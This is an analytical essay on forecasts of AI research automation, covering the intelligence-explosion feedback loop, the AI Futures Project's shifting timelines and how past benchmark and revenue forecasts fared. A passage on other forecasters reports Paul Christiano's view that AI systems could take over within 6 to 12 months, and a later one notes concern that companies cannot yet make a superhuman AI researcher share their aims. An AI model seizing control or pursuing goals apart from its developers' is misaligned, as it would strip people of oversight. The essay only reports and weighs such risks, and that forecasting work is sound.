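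The main reply, made in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is that more efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips and train each model faster. If the compute needed per experiment fell exactly as fast as efficiency rose, the threshold would return to r = 1. This reply is weaker if new methods help mainly in very large training runs, because the company would still need such runs to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better methods for the first, text-prediction stage of training have raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for different methods.

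Data could be another limit, because some of the progress people credit to better algorithms comes from better training data. A company can filter bad text out of its data only once, but it can keep making new tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI may be able to help with that.

Some of the work may also need people, and by Amdahl's law even a small share would limit the overall speed-up. AI might help enormously with some parts of training and hardly at all with others, in which case growth would speed up briefly and then slow. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers have noticed that agents pick the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements, and METR's expenditure horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun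 fits this pattern.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by comparing two growth rates. Software efficiency and research effort (staff and chips for experiments) each roughly tripled every year, which makes r about 1. That is the threshold, so a small error in either rate could change which side of it r falls on. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would put r between 0.8 and 2.1 if research effort grew at the same rate as before. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every six months and concludes that it has probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

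Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than the threefold figure implies.

The other half of the estimate is how much a better model helps with research. AI does only part of the work, so doubling software efficiency doesn't double the speed of research, though the simple model assumes it does. Cunningham's team uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which a doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

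The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers 4 times as productive, as they reported in the spring, the gain is 9 per cent per point.

Nine per cent is a generous estimate, because staff probably overestimated their uplift and research also depends on chips. Greenblatt's formula with an uplift of 2 gives a gain of 2.4 per cent per point, less than a sixth of what the loop needs to sustain itself. Naam argued in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, and a figure in that range is plausible for the whole period.

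However, both calculations average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to writing most of Anthropic's code. A forecast for 2027 needs to reflect how much the latest models help, and METR's later assessment allows a rough update. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's first forecast after that assessment, includes a calculation that assumes AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. If software research produces half of all progress and AI speeds up only that half, software research would have gone from 1.4 to 2.4 times its speed without AI, a rise of 71 per cent.

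A rise of 71 per cent would work out to 15 per cent per point only if it came from fewer than 4 points of ECI. Anthropic's models had been gaining about a point a month and have sped up since, so the rise more likely came from 6 to 12 points, which would make the gain 5 to 9 per cent per point. If r is 1, the loop is still too weak by a factor of about 2 or 3. If r is 2, the threshold is only about 8 per cent, and the loop may already be strong enough.

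This agrees with what two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a July note for METR (2026). They called their calibration "very loose" and said the least certain link was the extent to which better models speed up the search for better algorithms. They found several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they could not rule out a long, rapid one.

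A company's progress can keep accelerating even when the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, because better models earn more money, which buys more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes wider loops in which AI also improves chip designs and then the factories that make chips. Each wider loop is more likely to sustain itself but takes longer to complete.

### Four sets of dates from one group

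The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts often enough to show which evidence moves them. These are the medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's model for *AI 2027* had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

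In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier because agents had improved faster than they expected. METR had revised its time horizons, and new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a 4-month doubling time, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

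These forecasts depended heavily on the assumption that horizons would grow faster and faster. The best public models that spring had an 80 per cent horizon of a little over an hour. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 11 doublings away. At a steady 4 months per doubling, models would reach it around the end of 2029, so Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 depended on doubling times getting shorter. People disagree strongly about whether they will, and also about what horizon would be long enough. If one forecaster thinks a one-month horizon is enough and another thinks it must be ten years, their dates differ by 28 months even if both assume 4-month doublings.

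In August the group therefore added uplift as an anchor, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls its favourite method. The method assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. (An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.) Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

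The advantage of this method is that its forecast depends much less on the uplift required. If the Automated Coder needed an uplift of 40 instead of 20, it would arrive only about five months later. The doubling time matters more, and the evidence for it is poor. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain doubled about every 2 months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose 5 partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. At 3.5 months the Automated Coder arrives in late 2027, and at 8 months in mid-2029.

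The group also tried anchoring its model to AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which its members found somewhat encouraging. But the members' 90th-percentile dates remained far apart, at April 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2050 for Brendan Halstead and 2070 for Lifland.

### The jump in November

METR's report on Anthropic changed this within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, with medians from May to November. In August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

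They were surprised by how much AI was already helping. In August, the fastest of their model's forecasts had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. The December assumption that speed-ups would be small before full automation now looks wrong.

They used several methods to estimate the new date, including these:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
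|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in the models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the old model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model many times with different settings and discards every run in which AI's contribution in November isn't about 1.7. In the remaining runs, AI was already a good researcher. In the typical one, its judgement in September 2026 matches a median human researcher's. Also requiring a contribution of 1.2 in May makes the dates later.

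Discarding the other runs assumes that the 1.7 is correct, but that figure comes from METR's best guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. A measurement that looks this unlikely may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. Someone who started from the old model's 4 per cent should then give the figure only a 20 per cent chance of being true. The old model may deserve less trust than this calculation gives it. Lifland and colleagues looked for its mistake and couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

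The methods in the table also share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Extrapolating from self-reported uplift relies least on METR's 80 per cent figure, and it gives the latest date even though staff probably exaggerate their uplift. But most of the methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, but my median is 2028, later than the group's.

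### What other forecasters expect

Few other forecasters were as confident before November. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts both the computation used in training and improvements in how well methods use it. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

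The panel also said how particular evidence would change its answers. If AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 per cent, while the experts' would hardly change, at 20.5 per cent. Superhuman scores on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench wouldn't change either group's median much, because many of the forecasters already expected them. Even if a threefold acceleration happened, the groups disagreed widely about what would follow. The experts gave a median chance of over 18 per cent to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, and the superforecasters gave less than 0.5 per cent. The panel was too small for the exact medians to mean much, but the month-long projects are a useful test, and agents haven't yet clearly passed it.

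In February 2026, Kwa published a simpler version of the AI Futures model with eight parameters. It predicted that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have a true automated researcher by March 2028, but a company can set a target that it expects to miss.

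Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR grew out of, gave one of the most alarming forecasts in November. He expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought the AI Futures Project had gone a little too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. He also thought many people should have changed their minds months earlier, since AI companies had been describing this acceleration all along.

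In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same week as the AI Futures Project's new dates, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, by contrast, expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what models can do. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise itself each time a company releases a better model. They still accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast, and they take the automation of AI research seriously.

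This view is compatible with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 because it mostly concerns what happens outside AI companies. Inside one, the same people build the tool, use it and decide how the work is organised, so institutions delay adoption much less. The view conflicts more directly with the forecast that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, although AI might be able to do every office job long before most offices allow it to.

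### What they disagree about

Much of the disagreement about dates is over research judgement, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project treats it as a quantity that has been rising and will keep rising. Sceptics interviewed by The Attack Surface, a newsletter, doubt that training can produce it, since nobody has an answer key for which hypotheses will turn out well. They add that even veteran researchers can't reliably pick the big ideas in advance. That second point partly undermines the first, because if the best researchers often guess wrong, an automated researcher doesn't have to be brilliant to match them, and it can make up for mediocre judgement by running more experiments.

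But trying more things takes chips, so someone who is optimistic about agents' judgement can still expect a shortage of compute to limit progress. Good judgement is most valuable when experiments are scarce. Today's agents write code quickly but choose projects less well than people, so they are strong in the part of research that is no longer the bottleneck. A company could test whether chips or labour matter more by giving randomly chosen teams twice as many chips or twice as much AI labour and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar experiment. They also suggest an easier substitute, asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

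The forecasters also disagree about whether skill at checkable work carries over to other work. Cunningham's team considers an acceleration in narrow abilities more likely in the near term than one in broad abilities. AI might improve quickly at making training efficient, solving mathematical problems and writing software, but slowly at work with no clear right answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan already see such a gap widening. The feedback loop doesn't need broad abilities to keep going, so one of the AI Futures Project's two forecasts could be right and the other wrong. A reader could accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still doubt that AI will be able to run a law firm a few months later.

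The best argument that the gap would close is that automated researchers could work on closing it. They might, for example, discover how to make a model learn from a few examples while it works, the ability Patel considers missing. But this again requires judgement about which unproven ideas to pursue, and no current benchmark measures how close such a breakthrough is.

### A deliberate slowdown

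The AI Futures Project's dates assume full speed, so an ordinary forecast also has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If there were a 60 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 at full speed, and a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the overall chance would be 45 per cent. METR's panel, by contrast, estimated the chance of an acceleration in the world as its members expected it to be, so its 20 per cent isn't directly comparable with a date from the AI Futures Project.

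A forecast can also contribute to a slowdown that makes it wrong. After publishing its new dates, Lifland's team called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, because it thinks companies don't yet know how to make a superhuman AI researcher share their aims. The group had already described such a path in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

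Progress can also slow for less deliberate reasons. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects. Having fewer chips would slow AI research almost immediately if experiments are the bottleneck, but would delay a self-sustaining acceleration by much less if r is well above 1 and software can make up for the missing chips.

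## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Nobody can check forecasts for 2027 or 2028 yet, but forecasters used the same methods for 2025 and 2026, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Some forecasters extended a curve through past scores. Others polled many people and took the median, or wrote detailed quantitative scenarios such as *AI 2027*.

All three methods overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. A curve fitted in February 2025 gave 87 per cent for the start of 2026. The median answer in a survey that closed in January 2025 was 88 per cent for the end of that year, when the best score was 81. *AI 2027* had the largest error over the shortest period. It predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent within a few months, by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5. The three errors aren't independent, because all the forecasts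 drew on the same run of fast-rising scores.

### Fitting a curve

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) produced the 87 per cent. Their method goes from a date to a general rating, and from the rating to a benchmark score:

1. They took each model's release date and its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, turns these votes into one number per model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their comparisons.
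2. They kept only the models that had set a record when they came out, and drew a straight line through their ratings over time. Extending the line gives a rating for the best model at a future date.
3. Using all the models with known scores, they fitted an S-curve from rating to score: score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(aR + b)), where R is the rating and a and b are the numbers that fit best.
4. They read the future rating off the line and put it into the curve.

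The S-curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If every 100 rating points triple the odds of success on a benchmark, a model that scores 25 per cent would rise to 50, 75, 90 and then 96 per cent with each additional 100 points.

Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on past data before using it. They sorted 38 models by date into four groups, then predicted each later group's scores on six older benchmarks by fitting the method to all the groups before it. The typical error for record-setting models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. The error fell to 8.2 points when they replaced the Elo rating with a number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, but they chose Elo because nearly every leading model has a rating.

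Agents' scores depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33 per cent of the bugs with a simple scaffold and 62 per cent with the best public one, a difference larger than any of the forecasting errors so far. So there were two forecasts for January 2026, 54 per cent with a simple scaffold and 87 per cent with the best available.

The same team forecast scores on two other benchmarks covered by the survey. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench is METR's set of research-engineering tasks, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's work gets 1.

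| Benchmark | Best score before the forecasts | Fitted curve | Survey median | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55 per cent (72 with o3) | 87 per cent | 88 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Cybench | 35 per cent | 66 per cent | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve and the survey were about equally accurate on the first two, but the survey was much more accurate on the third. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before the spread of reasoning models, and their RE-Bench data came from runs in which METR hadn't tried hard to get the most out of each model. Their central date for expert-level performance on RE-Bench was December 2026, about a year too late. The actual date fell within their 95 per cent interval, but that interval was so wide, from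 August 2025 to May 2033, that this is only weak evidence of accuracy.

### Asking people

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the 421 respondents came mainly from social media and AI Digest's newsletter, and most were fairly new to the field. They were self-selected and took fast progress seriously. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

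The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that software can check, was 40 per cent, and the outcome was 40.7. This accuracy was partly luck, because the median combined some forecasts that were far too low with others that were slightly too high. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 per cent to about 25. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) compared the answers given before and after the announcement. o3 had already passed the median of the earlier answers, while the later answers were a little too high.

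Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the result. For the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 per cent of the ranges contained it, which is about right. For revenue, only 58 per cent did. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew almost fivefold, so even from the correct starting point they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion.

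But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, concluded in Planned Obsolescence that she too had erred in both directions, having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

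The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more careful poll. The Forecasting Research Institute has put new questions to the panel about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2 per cent, in at least one year, of a world-events forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on a public forecasting site.

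LEAP's members are better qualified than AI Digest's readers, but their forecasts were further off. Only 23 per cent of the experts predicted that models would max out FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that he expected 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. Models reached 40 per cent before 2026 began and 94 per cent by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he forecast 23 per cent for the end of 2026, again well above the average, but the best model had already scored 53 per cent a year before that date.

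AI's progress on famous open problems was the biggest surprise. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about 28 years earlier, in September 2026. LEAP's experts had put the chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 at 60 per cent, which, if spread evenly over the years, implies only about 5 per cent by September 2026. Todd had put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy".

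### Grading a scenario

The *AI 2027* team has graded its own scenario. For each number in it, the team estimated a pace, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In the story, a company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out. OpenAI reached that valuation in October 2025, after six months, so the pace was one third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

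In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated, based on the predictions for 2025, that overall progress was at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. It later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent, and by August it gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

These figures depend on how the results are averaged. In February the group averaged its results by category, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent depending on the type of average. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The group preferred the lower figures, so it wasn't simply choosing the ones that made the scenario look most accurate.

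Agents' time horizons have grown at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. The higher figure is relative to a central run of the forecasters' model, and the lower one to their published graph, which contained an error and rose faster than that run. A reader who saw the graph in April 2025 could reasonably say that progress has fallen well short of it, though the forecasters could defend their model as almost exactly right.

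In August the AI Futures Project also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was for SWE-bench Verified, where scores had risen only about a fifth as much as predicted. Dropping it probably raised the average, so some of the apparent recovery from 65 per cent may come from the change of method. It was reasonable to leave out forecasts that had already come due, but the February and August figures aren't strictly comparable.

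Research uplift was far behind the scenario in August, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of what uplift was when the scenario began. Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic reversed this. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The change is probably due to nobody having measured uplift well before, since three months of progress can't explain most of it. The new figure also depends on evidence that outsiders can't see.

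The scenario's non-numerical predictions have mostly held up for 2025 and early 2026, but those for the middle of 2026 have done worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's leading AI projects and prioritises buying chips, but the authors have seen no sign of this. They were about right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind the American ones, but wrong that leading companies would by now be secure against organised criminals and disgruntled employees. Their largest numerical error was about public concern, and AI Digest's respondents made the same error.

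*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and the group treats the Automated Coder as arriving 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. If events move at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 1.75 years becomes 2.33 and the milestone arrives in mid-2027. At 60 per cent it arrives in early 2028, and at 90 per cent in March 2027. The calculation assumes that the scenario will stay right about the order of events, as it has been so far. It also assumes a constant pace, which is odd for a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development.

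The authors graded their own forecasts, which is a reason for caution even though they published a spreadsheet that anyone can check. They decided which sentences counted as predictions, what would make a prediction correct, and how to estimate quantities, such as uplift, that have no official figure. Grades from an outsider using criteria fixed in April 2025 would be more convincing.

### Did almost everyone expect too little?

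Todd argued in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He said superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. He suggests reading "in six months" from a company head as "in six to 18 months". Predicting six months for something that can take 18 seems more than slightly optimistic to me, but the underestimates were often much bigger.

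He is clearly right about mathematics and hard programming tests. He is also right about revenue, which even *AI 2027* underestimated for 2026. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

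But forecasters expected too much on plenty of questions. All three methods overshot on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters overestimated public concern, and the *AI 2027* scenario has mostly predicted developments too early. If Naam is right about agents' work inside OpenAI and Google, forecasts based on benchmarks have also overstated the length of real tasks that agents can finish. Most people on Todd's panel correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

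The timing of Todd's check also favours his conclusion. We can tell that a forecast of 23 per cent by the end of 2026 was too low as soon as a model passes 23 per cent, but we can't tell that it was too high until the year ends. Grading forecasts before they are due therefore produces a higher share of underestimates than a final count would. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may still prove too high, as he says. The bias from early grading is too small to explain a score of 94 per cent where most people expected less than 32, but it does weaken his claim about "almost everyone".

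Older records are similarly mixed. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a six-year-old survey of 352 AI scientists and judged their predictions for 32 milestones "just right" on the whole. Forecasters seem to have been least reliable about the hard, checkable tests on which reasoning models later made fast progress.

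The evidence that experts beat superforecasters is weaker. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from both groups to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Most of those questions weren't about AI, so experts could still be better at forecasting it. But both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

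Both groups have also revised their forecasts since. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected an agent to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the end of 2026, the two medians were almost identical, at tasks of around three and a half hours at the same success rate, and Claude Mythos Preview had come close to that before the survey closed. Over nine months, the superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual importance by about twice as much as the experts had. Good forecasters should revise their estimates in this way after a run of surprises. People who learned to forecast on wars and elections, where little usually changes, may have started too low on AI and then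 corrected faster.

### Where the errors came from

Todd attributes some of his errors to expecting scores to rise in a straight line. If each step of progress doubles the odds of success, a model that scores 2 per cent rises only to about 4, but the same step takes a model from 10 to 18 per cent, from 50 to 67, or from 90 to 95. Someone who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 per cent and expects another two points next time will badly underestimate progress for several years, then overestimate it as scores approach 100 per cent.

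On FrontierMath, though, the choice of starting point mattered more than the shape of the curve. The best score rose from 2 per cent in November 2024 to 41 per cent at the end of 2025. An S-curve that continues this growth in the odds for nine more months gives 89 per cent by September 2026, while a straight line gives 67. The actual score was 94 per cent. But a forecaster could just as reasonably have started from o3's 24 per cent in December 2024, on the grounds that o3 was a one-off jump. The S-curve then gives only 55 per cent, and the straight line 53.

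That choice is a judgement about whether a recent change of trend will last, and Todd thinks he made his main mistake here. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether progress would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the old one, and he often forecast something halfway between. An ability that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold if it doubles every four months. The midpoint on a log scale is about 26-fold, which is a sensible hedge if both trends seem equally likely but will be wrong whichever one holds.

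People can also trust a recent jump too much, as the AI Digest respondents did, slightly, after o3. Epoch AI's reviewer made a bigger mistake. In May 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to go well past 50 per cent by the end of the year and thought even 75 wasn't unreasonable. The result was 40.7 per cent, but nine months later it was 94, and he had come closer than almost anyone to predicting that rise.

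Some errors came from forecasting what companies would publish instead of what models could do. According to Epoch AI, many respondents thought companies would hesitate to report high scores on Cybench, since skill at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny, but companies reported them anyway. Other errors came from not checking the details of a benchmark. For example, a few respondents predicted RE-Bench scores higher than the test allows.

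Question wording can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares two answers from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some gap is reasonable, because a company may take years to adopt a machine that already exists, but 69 years seems too long for that to be the whole explanation. Even for a single definition, the way the question is phrased can shift the median by 10 to 15 years.

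Readers can also misunderstand the answers. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked its members what share of the panel would later say that each one best matched reality. The first report treated these shares as probabilities, so 23 per cent for the rapid scenario looked like a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. An expected share is different from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be 95 per cent sure that the candidate will win. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the error, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, for example with household robots, so pessimists about AI progress had no option that fitted their view.

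Benchmarks also stop being informative as models approach the maximum score. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems are faulty, and all the models it has tested have together solved 87 per cent of them. A forecast of 88 per cent was therefore close to predicting that a single model would solve every problem that any of them had solved. At scores that high, a few faulty problems can affect the results more than a real difference between two models. Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, so a forecast for 2030 has to use a test that doesn't exist yet or a measure with no maximum, such as the time horizon.

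Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* counted every problem that any model had solved in any of more than 100 runs. The total came to 57 per cent of the benchmark, and Epoch AI estimated that more attempts would never take it past 70. That may well have been correct for the models of 2025, but it would have been too low as a forecast for the following year, because new models can solve problems that the old ones would not have solved in any number of attempts.

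### From one-year forecasts to 2030

Most of the forecasts with known results were made about a year ahead, and parts of the test on 38 models covered only two months. Misjudging the pace of progress causes larger errors in longer forecasts. If progress runs at 75 per cent of the expected speed, something forecast for one year away arrives four months late, and something forecast for five years away arrives 20 months late. This calculation assumes a constant pace, and people disagree about whether the pace will stay constant from 2027 onwards.

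There are also too few results to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose someone gives ten ranges and claims to be 80 per cent sure of each. If the claim is accurate, exactly eight of the ranges will contain the result about 30 per cent of the time. If the true rate is only 60 per cent, this will still happen about 12 per cent of the time. A score of eight out of ten is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second, and even that assumes the ten questions are independent. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so five of them may provide little more evidence than two.

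Accuracy about 2025 hasn't separated optimists from sceptics either. The AI Digest respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, but a gap of that size would often arise by chance. The optimists had tended to forecast higher scores, but part of the disagreement is about what a high score means. The 2025 scores fit both the view that an agent which beats experts on RE-Bench is close to automating research and the view that RE-Bench is much tidier than real research.

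When a benchmark has several past scores and room left to rise, the median forecast of a well-informed group has usually been within 10 or 15 points a year ahead. It is reasonable to trust such forecasts only within that margin and over that period. For events with no past scores to extend, such as the solution of a famous problem, even large groups of specialists were wrong by decades. Their forecasts for full automation rely on the same kind of judgement, so I would give their late dates less weight than the number of forecasters suggests, though the early dates are also untested.

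In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. The short record of forecasts doesn't rule out any of these. The most useful new results would be about uplift, because the forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on it. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, this year's AI Digest survey covers uplift as well as benchmarks and revenue, and its answers are due at the end of this month.
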